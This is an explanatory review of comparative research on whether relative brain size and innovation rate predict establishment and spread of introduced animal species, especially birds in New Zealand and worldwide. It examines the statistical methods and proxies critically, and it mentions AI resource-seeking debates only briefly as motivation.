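# Does cognitive capacity predict expansion and resource acquisition across animal species?

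## The question, and what counts as expansion and resource acquisition

Comparative biologists ask whether species with greater cognitive capacity settle new places more often, take more food, hold more ground or become more numerous than other species. Cognitive capacity here means how well an animal learns, solves problems and changes its behaviour. Researchers have tested few species directly, so most studies rely on a stand-in, usually relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body mass.

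The question also matters in debates about whether advanced AI systems will seek resources, where both sides have cited animals as evidence. Whether that evidence supports either side depends a good deal on what biologists counted as success for a species.

### Several kinds of success

A species that people carry outside its native range must pass through several stages before it counts as invasive. *Invasion stages*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, lists these as transport, introduction, establishment and spread, with barriers between them such as captivity, survival, reproduction and dispersal. A species is introduced when it is released or escapes in the new place. It establishes when it founds a population that sustains itself, and it spreads when that population's range grows. An invasive species has both established and spread, and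 many definitions also require that it do harm.

Researchers use different rules to apply these terms to old records. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, scored each release separately. A release succeeded if it left a persistent population on that island or in that state, and they excluded releases less than 20 years old because the outcome might still change. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, scored whole species. They counted a species as established if at least one population abroad had lasted as long as the species' longest recorded lifespan, and as spread if at least one such population had expanded well beyond where people released it. A mammal that failed on nine islands and took hold on a tenth would therefore count as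 nine failures and one success in the first study, but as one established species in the second.

Capellini and colleagues also warn against merging the stages. If a trait helps newly released animals survive but hinders their descendants from spreading, a study that compares invasive species with all other species might find no effect, because the loss at one stage cancels the gain at the one before. Their remedy is to test each stage only on the species that passed the previous one.

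Much of what people mean by taking resources falls outside this sequence. A species can be abundant within a small range or thinly scattered over a huge one, and each individual can use a lot of energy or very little. A population's total use is the number of individuals multiplied by what each one uses, so a few elephants can use as much as a great many mice. An animal can also get part of its food by stealing what another animal has already obtained, which biologists call kleptoparasitism. None of these implies the others. A species that steals food need not be common, and a very common species may never have left its native range.

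The Eurasian tree sparrow shows that a species can establish itself in a new place without spreading far. Arduser's *Avian Aliens* reports that between 20 and 34 of these birds were released in St. Louis in April 1870, and the species has lived there ever since. Rowe (2020), in *Eurasian Tree Sparrow, Passer montanus*, attributes the release to German immigrants who wanted the birds of their homeland. A century and a half later, the sparrow had spread around the city, through part of Illinois and up into Iowa, and had caused no apparent problems. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Eurasian Tree Sparrow* puts its whole North American range in and near the St. Louis area. The house sparrow, a close relative that people also introduced, colonised the continent. The two species would therefore score the same on establishment, but the house sparrow would score far higher on spread. It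 isn't obvious that cognition explains the difference. Audubon's *Eurasian Tree Sparrow* suggests that the house sparrow, which reached St. Louis at about the same time and seems more aggressive and adaptable, may keep its relative out of other areas.

### Why a larger brain might help, and what it costs

The main reason to expect a link between brains and expansion is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that large brains protect animals from environmental change by letting them invent and learn new responses. According to the hypothesis, an animal with a large brain for its body learns and innovates more readily, which gives it behavioural flexibility, the ability to change its behaviour when conditions change. When introduced to a new place, it should therefore find unfamiliar foods sooner, get better at avoiding new predators, and adjust to its surroundings. Fewer of the newcomers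 should then die, so the founding population should last.

Sol and colleagues describe two ways a small founding population can die out, and a large brain could help with either. Deaths may outnumber births because the newcomers cannot find enough food or cope with new enemies. Even if births outnumber deaths on average, the population may still die out through bad luck, such as a hard winter or a year in which nearly all the young are male. Such bad luck does less damage when adults live long, so anything that keeps adults alive also gives some protection against it. Sol and colleagues concede that the mechanisms are less well understood than the general idea.

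There is separate evidence for parts of the chain. In *Large-brained mammals live longer*, González-Lagos, Sol and Reader compared 493 mammal species and found that those with larger relative brain size live longer and have longer reproductive lives, after allowing for diet, habitat, metabolism and how much each species had been studied. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports the same pattern in birds. The evidence that variable environments favour large brains is more mixed. Birds in more variable environments do tend to have larger brains, but body size accounts for most of the variation in absolute brain size (mass or volume, not corrected for body size). *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* attributes only 4% of that variation to the environment, though the share is much higher in some groups, such as owls (44%). *Alternative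 ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives grouse as an example of birds that live all year in harsh, variable habitats without relatively large brains.

Even if large brains are useful, not every species has one. The usual explanation is that brain tissue uses an unusual amount of energy for its weight. As van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, a starving animal cannot reduce this supply, and an interruption generally does lasting harm to brain development and cognitive performance. The demand is hardest for the young to meet. A juvenile mammal's brain is large relative to its body and still developing, and the animal has not yet learned the skills that would help it get enough food, so its parents have to supply the energy. Large brains also take a long time to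 develop, which González-Lagos and colleagues note raises the offspring's risk of dying and delays breeding.

Classic theory favours fast breeders as colonists, because a newly released group of a few dozen animals stays small, and therefore fragile, for longer if it breeds slowly. Capellini and colleagues contrast this with a newer model in which fast breeders are the fragile ones because they are also short-lived, while long-lived animals can put off breeding in a bad year and put more effort into it in a good one.

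Van Schaik and colleagues treat the drawbacks and benefits of large brains as complementary explanations of brain size, and both also matter for explaining expansion. We can't tell from theory whether a brain that keeps more adults alive but delays breeding would help a species to establish, hurt it, or make no difference on balance. An animal whose brain uses a lot of energy doesn't necessarily eat more, because a lineage can also offset that use by putting less energy into digestion, growth or reproduction.

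### Introductions as a natural experiment

A clean test would be to release hundreds of species in places where they have never lived and see which survive. Sol and colleagues note that this is generally neither practical nor ethical with vertebrates. However, people have introduced species to new places for thousands of years for other reasons. For birds alone, *The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) describes 27,723 distribution records of 971 species introduced to 230 countries and administrative areas, going back to 6000 BCE.

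Introductions are valuable because people who release animals sometimes record how many there were and what became of them, including the failures. When animals colonise a place on their own, biologists rarely see the ones that arrived and died. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that natural colonists go through the same stages and meet the same barriers as introduced animals. If so, lessons from introductions should apply to natural colonisation, except for the journey, because people transport introduced animals.

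The number of animals released strongly affects whether they establish a population. Biologists use the term introduction effort, or propagule pressure, for how many individuals people released and how often. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 56 studies and found that it had a clear positive effect on establishment. In the 11 experimental studies with usable raw data, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishing by about 11. At that rate, a release with a 10% chance of success would have about a 55% chance if it were ten times larger. Most of the rise came between 10 and 100 individuals.

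Studies disagree about whether releasing more birds makes a species more likely to establish itself. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, looked at 227 releases of two to ten birds and found that larger releases did not tend to succeed more often: 18 of 67 releases of two birds succeeded, against 4 of 17 releases of ten. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, re-analysed the same global dataset, attributed the negative conclusion to faulty statistics, and found a strong positive relationship. If release size starts to matter only at about ten birds, the lack of a trend among smaller releases is weak evidence against the relationship anyway. Studies of whether brain size predicts establishment therefore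 have to account for release numbers. If people released large-brained species in larger groups, an analysis that ignored group size would mistake its effect for an effect of brain size.

Even with good release numbers, every study of this kind faces three problems. One is that the record covers only species that people chose to move or carried accidentally on ships. In a sample of 518 mammals, 172 of them introduced, Capellini and colleagues found that species with high reproductive output and long reproductive lives were far more likely to have been introduced. Such a bias could distort a test of brain size if people had also favoured species with large or small brains. Sol and colleagues checked this for their mammals and found that the introduced species had the same relation of brain mass to body mass as the rest. This makes a bias in brain size less likely, but whole groups of mammals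 are missing from the record, and the results may not apply to them.

Places also differ in how easy they are to invade. *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* found that whether birds establish depends primarily on conditions at the place of release, especially a suitable climate and the presence of other groups of alien species. Traits of the species and the size of the founding population also matter, but less. The result is based on more than 4,000 bird introductions, according to a researcher's summary in The Conversation. If large-brained species were mostly released in easy places, they would establish more often even if their brains gave them no advantage. To guard against this, Sol and colleagues grouped releases by region. They also checked whether each species was introduced within its home region and whether it already lived in farmland,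 gardens or towns, where most introduced mammals ended up.

The remaining problem is that related species are not independent of each other, and it needs a longer explanation.

### Correcting for relatedness

Suppose people released ten bird species, five parrots and five quails. The parrots, which have large brains for their size, all established populations, and the quails, which have small brains, all failed. If the species were independent data points, this would be strong evidence that brain size predicts establishment. There are 252 ways to pick five successes out of ten species, and only one matches the five large-brained species exactly.

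But suppose the five parrots inherited their large brains, long lives and strong beaks from a single ancestor. Then large brains evolved only once, and any other trait inherited with them explains the results equally well. The ten species amount to roughly one comparison, between parrots and quails, which proves very little.

In a second version of the example, the ten species come from five families, two from each, and in every family the larger-brained species established while the smaller-brained one failed. Related species share much of their inheritance, so comparing them removes many rival explanations. If brain size made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and the chance of all five coming out this way would be 1 in 32. This is weaker evidence than the naive 1 in 252, but it is credible.

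Statistical corrections of this kind are called phylogenetic control. Researchers rarely have such neat pairs, so they build the relationships into the model. Sol and colleagues allowed the outcomes of releases to be correlated within a species, family or order, but not between different groups. This also accounts for the dependence between repeated releases of the same species, which were especially common for deer. González-Lagos and colleagues used an evolutionary tree directly. They assumed that species resemble each other in proportion to the ancestry they share, and estimated a number, lambda, that measures how well the data fit that assumption. A lambda near 0 means that relatedness makes no difference and the species can count as separate data points. A lambda near 1 means that relatives resemble each other as much as they would if the trait had drifted at random along the branches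 of the tree.

The correction cannot remove the effect of another trait that changed each time brain size did. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, a review of the field, lists this as one of the method's two main drawbacks, because correlational analyses cannot establish causes. The other is that researchers must infer past environments from present ones.

### Ability and drive

The outcomes described so far all record what animals got, not how much they wanted or whether they would have gone on taking more. The sparrows released in St. Louis, for example, proved able to feed themselves and breed there. That shows ability, which is separate from drive, meaning how strongly an animal is inclined to pursue resources and where it stops. Experiments have the same ambiguity, since a bird that ignores a puzzle box full of seed may be unable to open it or unwilling to go near it.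 Kimball, Cochran and colleagues (2024) measured wild-caught tree sparrows' aversion to novel objects and foods, which is closer to willingness than to skill. Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting (2020), in *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?*, point out that cognitive abilities are often correlated with motivation and personality, which makes the contribution of cognition hard to isolate. A large-brained species that establishes more often than its relatives has probably shown greater ability, but to show greater drive it would have to seek more than they do when the resources are equally easy for all of them to get.

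## How well brain size and innovation records measure cognition

Besides relative brain size, studies of birds often use innovation rate as a proxy for cognition. Innovation rate is the number of new foods and feeding techniques that observers have reported for a species. If these proxies measure cognition badly, a link between them and expansion is weak evidence that cognition predicts expansion.

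### Calculating relative brain size

Bigger animals generally have bigger brains, but not in proportion: a bird ten times heavier than another typically has a brain only about four times heavier. To allow for this, researchers plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass for many species and fit a straight line. The line gives the brain mass to expect at any body mass. A species' relative brain size is its residual, the distance by which it lies above or below the line. For 2,062 bird species, *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* found a slope of 0.594 and an intercept of −1.08. In grams and base-10 logarithms, that gives:

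log(expected brain mass) = 0.594 × log(body mass) − 1.08

A feral pigeon and a New Caledonian crow, a species known for making tools, both weigh roughly 300 g. The logarithm of 300 is 2.48, so the expected log brain mass is 0.39, which corresponds to about 2.5 g. A pigeon's brain weighs around 2.3 g, so it falls almost on the line, with a residual of −0.03. The crow's brain weighs around 7.5 g, so its residual is 0.48, meaning its brain is three times as heavy as expected. Some researchers instead report this ratio of actual to expected brain mass, called the encephalization quotient.

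Correcting for body size can change a species' rank a lot. Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) used 1,976 bird species to calculate relative brain size in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*. The greater adjutant, a stork weighing about 7.4 kg, has the heaviest brain of these species (34 g), but it ranks about 300th after the correction.

Researchers correct brain size for body size because part of every brain runs the body, and a larger body presumably needs more of it. If two species have equally large brains, the smaller-bodied one should have more left over for cognition, as *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* explains. The size of the correction depends on the slope of log brain mass against log body mass. Suppose one primate weighs ten times as much as another and has a brain three times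 as heavy. With a slope of 0.6, its brain should be four times as heavy, so it counts as small-brained. *A farewell to EQ*, a 2021 preprint, argues for a slope of only about 0.27 in primates, based on size differences between males and females of the same species. The expected ratio then falls to 1.9, and the same animal counts as large-brained. The preprint found that the lower slope fits the results of cognitive tests better than the usual encephalization quotient.

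The slope also differs among animals. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) found in *The evolution of mammalian brain size* that it shifted at major transitions in mammalian evolution, often along with marked changes in body size. A common line fitted through insect-eating mammals, monkeys and apes can therefore be badly misleading: the monkeys and apes with the largest brains fall below it, and the insect-eaters with the smallest brains fall above it. A change in body size can also alter the residual even when brain size stays the same. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that changes in carnivores' brain size have lagged behind changes in their body size. If so, a carnivore lineage that shrank recently would have a misleadingly high residual. Primates do not show this lag.

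### Brain size and performance on tests

Whether the correction helps is partly an empirical matter, and three large comparisons of test performance gave different answers.

Deaner and colleagues (2007) found that controlling for body size did not make brain size a better predictor of cognition in primates. They used a ranking of 24 primate genera that combined nine types of laboratory task, such as finding a way through a maze or working out which of several crossed strings leads to food. Few genera did well on one type and badly on another, according to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, so a single overall score was reasonable. The researchers then compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted that score. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the absolute sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain,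 predicted it well, but the measures that controlled for body size did not. One such measure, the encephalization quotient, ranks capuchins and gorillas in the wrong order, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*.

Deaner claimed that correcting brain size fully for body size is almost certainly a mistake, not that body size is irrelevant. Some correction is probably necessary, because elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, and men have larger brains than women without a consistent difference in IQ.

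MacLean and colleagues (2014) also found that absolute brain size best predicted performance, this time using two tests of self-control and 567 animals of 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tests. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque tube to get food. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to keep reaching around the side instead of straight for the food it could now see. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food in one place, watched someone move it, and had to search in the new place.

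This result has held up less well. The sample contained very few birds, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* later reported that these three species matched great apes on this kind of task with far smaller brains. The link with brain size was also significant only in monkeys and apes (p = 0.71 for other mammals). *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the moved-food task, although some groups contained only a few species. If most species are guessing, we can't learn much about their brains from their scores. The cylinder task is also in doubt. Parrots are good at waiting for a larger reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the task measures self-regulation badly in them.

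Relative brain size was a better predictor in carnivores. Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave 140 animals of 39 species in nine North American zoos a steel mesh box containing their favourite food, which they could open by sliding a bolt. Species under about 22 kg got a half-size box. Forty-nine animals (35%) opened the box. Species with larger brains for their body mass succeeded more often, but absolute brain size did not significantly predict success. Species that live in larger groups did no better than others.

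Family averages fit the link between relative brain size and success less well. Bears and the dog family had almost the same average relative brain size, but 9 of 13 bears opened the box, compared with only 6 of 25 animals in the dog family. The study used one task and tested at most nine animals of any species. In nine trials the animal opened the door but left the food, so success wasn't purely a measure of appetite.

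*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, still describes the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability as highly controversial. In each of these three comparisons, some measure of brain size predicted performance, but nobody could have said in advance which one would. Later researchers can therefore choose among measures, which gives them more chances to find a link by chance alone.

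### Counting innovations

Innovation rate is based on behaviour rather than brain size. Ornithology journals have long printed short notes on odd behaviour, and in the 1990s Louis Lefebvre and colleagues began collecting these to measure how inventive different birds are. They first found that innovation reports correlated with forebrain size relative to body size across 17 orders of birds, according to *Behavioral flexibility*.

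In *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009) used 2,182 reports on 803 species from 64 journals. They included a report if it described the behaviour with words such as "novel" or "not noted before". In one report, house sparrows set off an automatic sensor to open a bus station door. In another, herring gulls killed small rabbits by drowning them or dropping them on rocks.

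People see more new behaviour in birds they watch more. Overington and colleagues measured research effort as the number of scientific papers on each bird family, and it accounted for 75% of the variation in the number of innovations reported. They therefore corrected for research effort, much as other researchers correct brain size for body size. They fitted a line that predicts innovation reports from papers and used the residual, so a family scores high only if it has more reports than its number of papers predicts.

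They also distinguished new foods from new feeding techniques. A storm-petrel that eats decaying whale fat for the first time may just have come across a dead whale, whereas a warbler that starts catching insects in mid-air has changed how it feeds. The variety of new techniques predicted relative brain size much better than the number of new foods.

Counts of innovations rely on anecdotes, so they need checking against experiments, and the two generally agree. Lefebvre and Sol (2008), in *Brains, Lifestyles and Cognition*, report that more innovative birds and primates do better at reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two options brings food and must then switch when the experimenter swaps them. They list nine possible biases in the bird records and say that none explains the link between innovation and brain size. Imitation is an exception, because pigeons and quail can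 imitate despite their small brains and very few recorded innovations.

*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) gives perhaps the best support. It tested songbirds in captivity and compared the results with the field records. Species with more technical innovations solved more problems, and so did species with larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size. Records of eating new foods did not predict problem-solving. Studies that count all innovations together therefore mix a decent measure of problem-solving with a poor one.

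A species' absence from innovation records is weaker evidence about its cognition than its presence. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes ostriches, emus, bustards and turkeys as large birds with poor cognitive skills, and uses them to explain the lack of a correlation between innovation and absolute brain size in birds. But in 2025, *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reported innovation in the group that includes ostriches and emus. Such innovations may have been missing from earlier records because few people had given these birds problems to solve.

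Part of any link between innovation and expansion could arise because expansion leads to more reports of innovation. A bird that has already spread widely, or moved into towns, comes across more unfamiliar foods and has more people watching it. Correcting for the number of papers may not remove all of this bias. Sol Rueda and colleagues also corrected for the size of a species' range, whether it lives in towns or on islands, and whether it migrates.

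### Counting neurons

Sol Rueda and colleagues tried to settle the argument over absolute versus relative brain size by counting neurons. Researchers do this by grinding a piece of brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons, and counting a sample under a microscope. The team had counts for 111 bird species and compared them with innovation records for 99, leaving out owls because people rarely observe their behavior at night.

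Birds with more neurons innovated more, even after accounting for body mass. The number of neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that roughly corresponds to the mammalian neocortex, predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition. Birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less, if anything, because larger brains have more neurons but pack them less densely.

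This suggests that absolute and relative brain size are both imperfect measures of the number of neurons in the pallium, and that which one works better depends on the species in the sample. The pallium is a large part of a bird's brain, so a lineage that adds many neurons there ends up with a brain that is heavy both in absolute terms and relative to its body. Crows and parrots did this, and among their larger species the number of pallial neurons rises faster with body size than it does in ducks or hawks. But a bird can also have a heavy brain just because it has a heavy body, or a high relative brain size because its lineage evolved a smaller body, and neither requires extra neurons. Absolute and relative size together accounted for about 80% of the variation in the number of pallial neurons.

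Neuron counts also help explain how crows could match apes. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. But neuron counts don't explain everything. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* found that dogs have more neurons in the cerebral cortex than some carnivores with larger brains, which doesn't fit well with how dogs' wild relatives did on the puzzle boxes.

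Better learning also does not always require a bigger brain. Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, studied mice bred for high or low resting metabolism. The high-metabolism mice learned better, but their brains and hippocampus (a structure important for memory) were no larger. Their hippocampal neurons were more densely packed than those of unselected mice and used more energy. The statistics were borderline because the experiment had only six breeding lines. Still, the result suggests that a pattern across species may not describe how cognition changes within one.

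### The critics and the replies

In 2007, Healy and Rowe published the best-known critique of studies that compare brain size across species. They pointed out that total brain size mixes the parts that matter for learning with those for smell, sight and movement. They also warned that researchers were combining brain measurements that different people had made in different ways.

On the first point, Lefebvre and Sol reply that parts of the brain mostly increase in size together. In birds, the relative size of the whole brain accounts for 95% of the variation in the relative size of two pallial areas that matter for learning. On the second, Overington and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,197 species, all measured by one person using one method, and reached the same conclusions. These are good answers for birds, but they're less reassuring for comparisons between distantly related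 groups, where a gram of brain can hold very different numbers of neurons.

A harder objection to answer is that results depend on researchers' choices. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), writing on primates, and Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), on birds, argued that changing the dataset, the other variables in the model or the species in the sample can change the conclusion. For example, early studies of primates concluded that finding food had driven the evolution of cognition, and later ones that social life had. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000) showed that the method of correcting for body size could affect the answer. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017) then used a much larger sample and newer methods, and its results again supported the food explanation.

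Most of this criticism concerns studies that try to explain why large brains evolved. Studies of expansion instead use brain size as a predictor, so the criticism doesn't refute them directly. But they involve the same kinds of analytical choices, and a result that holds under only one set of choices deserves little weight. The link between innovation and relative brain size in birds is about equally strong whichever standard correction for body size researchers use, but *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between the two among 144 introduced birds. The puzzle-box result held when the researchers dropped species with few animals, though it weakened to borderline significance (p = 0.052) when they counted only each animal's first three attempts.

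### What a correlation with brain size can show

Measuring cognition imperfectly makes its real effects look smaller. Suppose brain size correlates with cognition at 0.5, cognition correlates with success in new places at 0.5, and brain size affects success only through cognition. Brain size would then correlate with success at just 0.25 and account for about 6% of the variation. A study of fifty species would miss an effect of that size more often than not. A small study that finds no link between brain size and expansion is therefore weak evidence that cognition doesn't matter.

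A positive correlation with brain size may not be due to cognition, because large brains go with other traits too. Large-brained birds also live longer, and birds with more pallial neurons tend to spend longer in the nest. A species might establish itself because of one of these traits rather than through learning. Researchers can control for lifespan, but if cognition helps animals live longer, doing so removes part of the effect they are looking for.

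The evidence would be more convincing if brain size and innovation rate both predicted success in the same species. Errors in measuring skulls don't affect what birdwatchers record, so a mistake in either measure would be less likely to explain the result. The evidence would be stronger still if the link held among close relatives, where differences in neuron density and in the slope relating brain size to body size matter least.

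## Introduced birds

Biologists turned to brain size and innovation after clutch size, body size, migration, nesting habits and plumage had given mixed results in predicting which introduced birds would establish. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a monograph on bird invasions, notes that studies of species' traits had generally failed to find links with establishment. Brain size and innovation rate have predicted establishment better in several studies over two decades. However, most of these studies share data and researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

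### New Zealand

People released dozens of bird species in New Zealand before 1907, and a history published in 1922 recorded the successes, the failures and the number of birds released. Sol and Lefebvre (2000) used this record for the first test, in *Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand*. They had brain measurements for 39 species, 19 of which had established. They left out three of the successes, including the mallard and the pheasant, because captive breeding may have produced those populations.

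They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of establishment depends on several traits at once. Species with larger brains for their body size established more often (p = 0.00002), after allowing for introduction effort, migration, the source of the brain data, and whether chicks leave the nest soon after hatching.

This p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The model had seven parameters for 36 species and accounted for 86% of the variation in success. Its coefficient for brain size was 23, which implies that each extra unit of relative brain size multiplies the odds of success by more than nine billion. Estimates this large usually appear when a model has enough parameters to separate almost every success from every failure, and their size then means very little. The p-value for brain size also rose to 0.019 when Sol and Lefebvre left out how chicks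 develop, so the result depended partly on the other variables in the model.

Several species did not fit the pattern. The tawny owl and the barn owl failed to establish themselves despite having two of the three largest relative brain sizes in the sample, while the northern bobwhite, a quail with one of the smallest, succeeded. The jackdaw also failed, although the model predicted it would succeed, but people had released only three of them.

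The test of innovation was more convincing. Sol and Lefebvre compared 19 pairs of related species from the same continent, one of which had become established in New Zealand while the other had not. The successful species had more recorded feeding innovations in 13 pairs, the same number in four, and fewer in two. The house sparrow had ten, and the tree sparrow, which failed in New Zealand, had two. The blackbird had 14, and the robin, which also failed, had five.

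Sol and Lefebvre counted only innovations from each bird's region of origin, so a species could not score higher just because it had done well abroad and found new foods there. But they did not adjust the counts for how much each species had been studied, and ornithologists have probably watched house sparrows more than tree sparrows.

### Other regions

A bird can also succeed in one country for reasons that have little to do with general ability. The mandarin duck established itself in Britain, perhaps because no native duck there nested in tree holes and ate acorns and beech nuts, but it has had little success elsewhere. *Behavioural flexibility and invasion success in birds* (Sol, Timmermans and Lefebvre, 2002) therefore covered 501 introductions of 69 species in several parts of the world, of which 231 (46%) succeeded.

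Relative brain size on its own accounted for 22% of the variation in success. It remained a significant predictor (p = 0.002) when the model also included each species' order, plumage and nest site, how often people had introduced it, and whether it often lives in towns. In 29 new pairings of close relatives, the more successful species had more innovations in 15 pairs and fewer in three, and the two species tied in 11. This time the researchers also corrected for the number of papers on each species, and the result held.

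The main weakness was that introduction effort was known for only 39 of the species. Among those, people had not released large-brained birds in larger numbers. In New Zealand, there was a slight tendency to release them in smaller numbers, which would have made an advantage for large brains harder to detect.

Birds that often live in towns also did much better than those that rarely do. Introduced birds tend to settle in places that people have altered, so familiarity with such places could instead explain the link between brain size and success. Or a large brain could help birds succeed partly by helping them live in such places. *Avian urban dwellers are better invaders due to their enhanced behavioral plasticity*, a 2015 conference abstract, argues for the second view. It reports that birds tolerant of towns in their native range establish more often abroad, and that these successful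 birds tend to have large brains for their size, use many habitats and spread their breeding over many attempts.

### The global test

The best-known study is *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005). It covered 646 introductions of 196 species, and 243 of the introductions (about 38%) succeeded. The coefficients were 0.526 for relative brain size, 0.625 for habitat generalism and 0.973 for introduction effort.

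We can't compare these numbers without knowing what one unit of each predictor means. Habitat generalism is the number of major habitat types, out of seven, found in a species' native range, so one unit is one more habitat type. Introduction effort is probably the base-10 logarithm of the number of birds released, so one unit would be a tenfold increase. Blackburn and colleagues measured it that way in 832 bird introductions and got almost the same coefficient, 0.96.

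The unit of brain size has to be inferred from related studies, and is most likely one standard deviation of the residuals. In the New Zealand data, relative brain size runs from about −2.5 for the chicken to 2.3 for the rook. If these scores were plain base-10 logarithms, the rook's brain would be nearly 200 times as heavy as expected, but the brain of the New Caledonian crow, a member of the same family, is only three times as heavy as expected. The researchers must therefore have rescaled the residuals. If the rook resembles the crow, one unit corresponds to a brain very roughly one and a half times as heavy in a body of the same size.

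If the 2005 study used the same scale, one more unit of relative brain size would multiply the odds by e^0.526, or 1.69. That would raise a 38% chance (odds of about 0.60) to about 50%, while one unit less would lower it to about 26%. One more habitat type would raise the chance from 38% to about 53%, and releasing ten times as many birds would raise it to about 61%.

With everything else equal, a bird two units below average, like the common quail, would have about a 17% chance of success, and a bird two units above average, slightly below the rook, would have about a 63% chance. This is a substantial effect if it is real, though even birds like the rook would fail more than a third of the time.

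*Avian invasions* (Vall-llosera 2012), a later doctoral thesis supervised by Sol, found almost the same thing. Vall-llosera assembled 2,760 introductions of 428 species from an updated version of the same database. In the best model, which used 635 of those introductions, brain size had a coefficient of 0.535, with a standard error of 0.204. Because the data overlap, this is more a check on the method than an independent replication.

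Its main addition was brood value, a measure of how much of a bird's lifetime reproduction depends on each breeding attempt. A bird that breeds once a year for ten years has ten attempts, so losing one matters less to it than to a bird with only three. Species with more lifetime breeding attempts established themselves more often. In the model, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the estimated odds of success by about 1.9, slightly more than a one-unit increase in relative brain size does.

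Brain size still predicted success when the model included brood value, so the longer lives of large-brained birds probably don't fully explain their success. Vall-llosera suggests that large brains and long lives may work together, since a bird that can skip a breeding season with little loss of lifetime reproduction has time to explore and learn where the food and dangers are.

The thesis also tested the classic theory that fast breeders make the best colonists, and found little support for it. Species with larger clutches did worse, and the maximum rate of population growth did not predict success. Among birds of equal relative brain size, however, faster breeders did slightly better, though the result was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Slow breeding may therefore put colonists at a disadvantage that large-brained birds make up for in other ways.

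Vall-llosera also used release size, habitat use, brain size and brood value to predict which introductions to Europe and Australia would succeed, and reports that the models were highly accurate. This is a useful test of the four factors together, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of brain size.

### Game birds and missing failures

The large number of game birds (pheasants, partridges, quails and their relatives) is one feature of the bird record that could inflate the link between brain size and establishment. They made up 404 of the 832 introductions that Blackburn and colleagues re-analysed. People released these birds in large numbers, but they established less often than other birds for a given release size. They also have small brains for their bodies, and all 11 members of the pheasant family in the New Zealand sample scored below −1 for relative brain size. A comparison that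 ignored relatedness could therefore mainly reflect the difference between game birds and other birds.

The 2002 study gives the best reason to think that brain size matters beyond the difference between game birds and other birds. Its model included each bird's order, which accounts for the average difference between those groups. With order and the other variables included, the evidence for brain size was much weaker but still present (the test statistic fell from 44 to 9.5). The paired comparisons also help because they compare quails with quails and finches with finches, though they test innovation rather than brain size.

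The other feature is that people may not have recorded some failed introductions. In Vall-llosera's database, 37% of introductions succeeded among those with a recorded number of birds released, compared with 51% among those without. People may have released more birds in the second group, but it seems at least as likely that poorly documented introductions entered the record mainly when they succeeded. This would distort the link with brain size only if observers overlooked the failures of some kinds of bird more than others. The 2005 study and Vall-llosera's best model both used introductions of known size, where the problem should be smaller.

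### Whether innovation explains the advantage

To test whether cognition explains the link, Sol, Duncan and colleagues used path analysis, which fits a set of regressions along a proposed causal chain, in this case from brain size to innovation rate to establishment. The indirect effect of brain size is the product of the coefficients for the two steps. If brain size predicted innovation with a coefficient of 0.7 and innovation predicted establishment with a coefficient of 0.6, for instance, the indirect effect would be 0.42. The direct effect is how strongly brain size still predicts establishment once innovation is in the model.

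They found an indirect effect of 0.43, through innovation, and a direct effect of 0.19, so innovation accounted for about 70% of the advantage of a large brain. They concluded that large brains help birds in new places mainly by making them more inventive.

The analysis used only 14 bird families. With so few, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.19 could easily be chance. Families may also be the wrong level for the question. In the 2002 data, Sol and colleagues found that 72% of the variation in success was between species of the same genus, which family averages leave out. Path analysis also assumes the order of the causes, so the same chain could fit just as well if some families have large brains, many innovations and high success for another reason, such as a varied diet.

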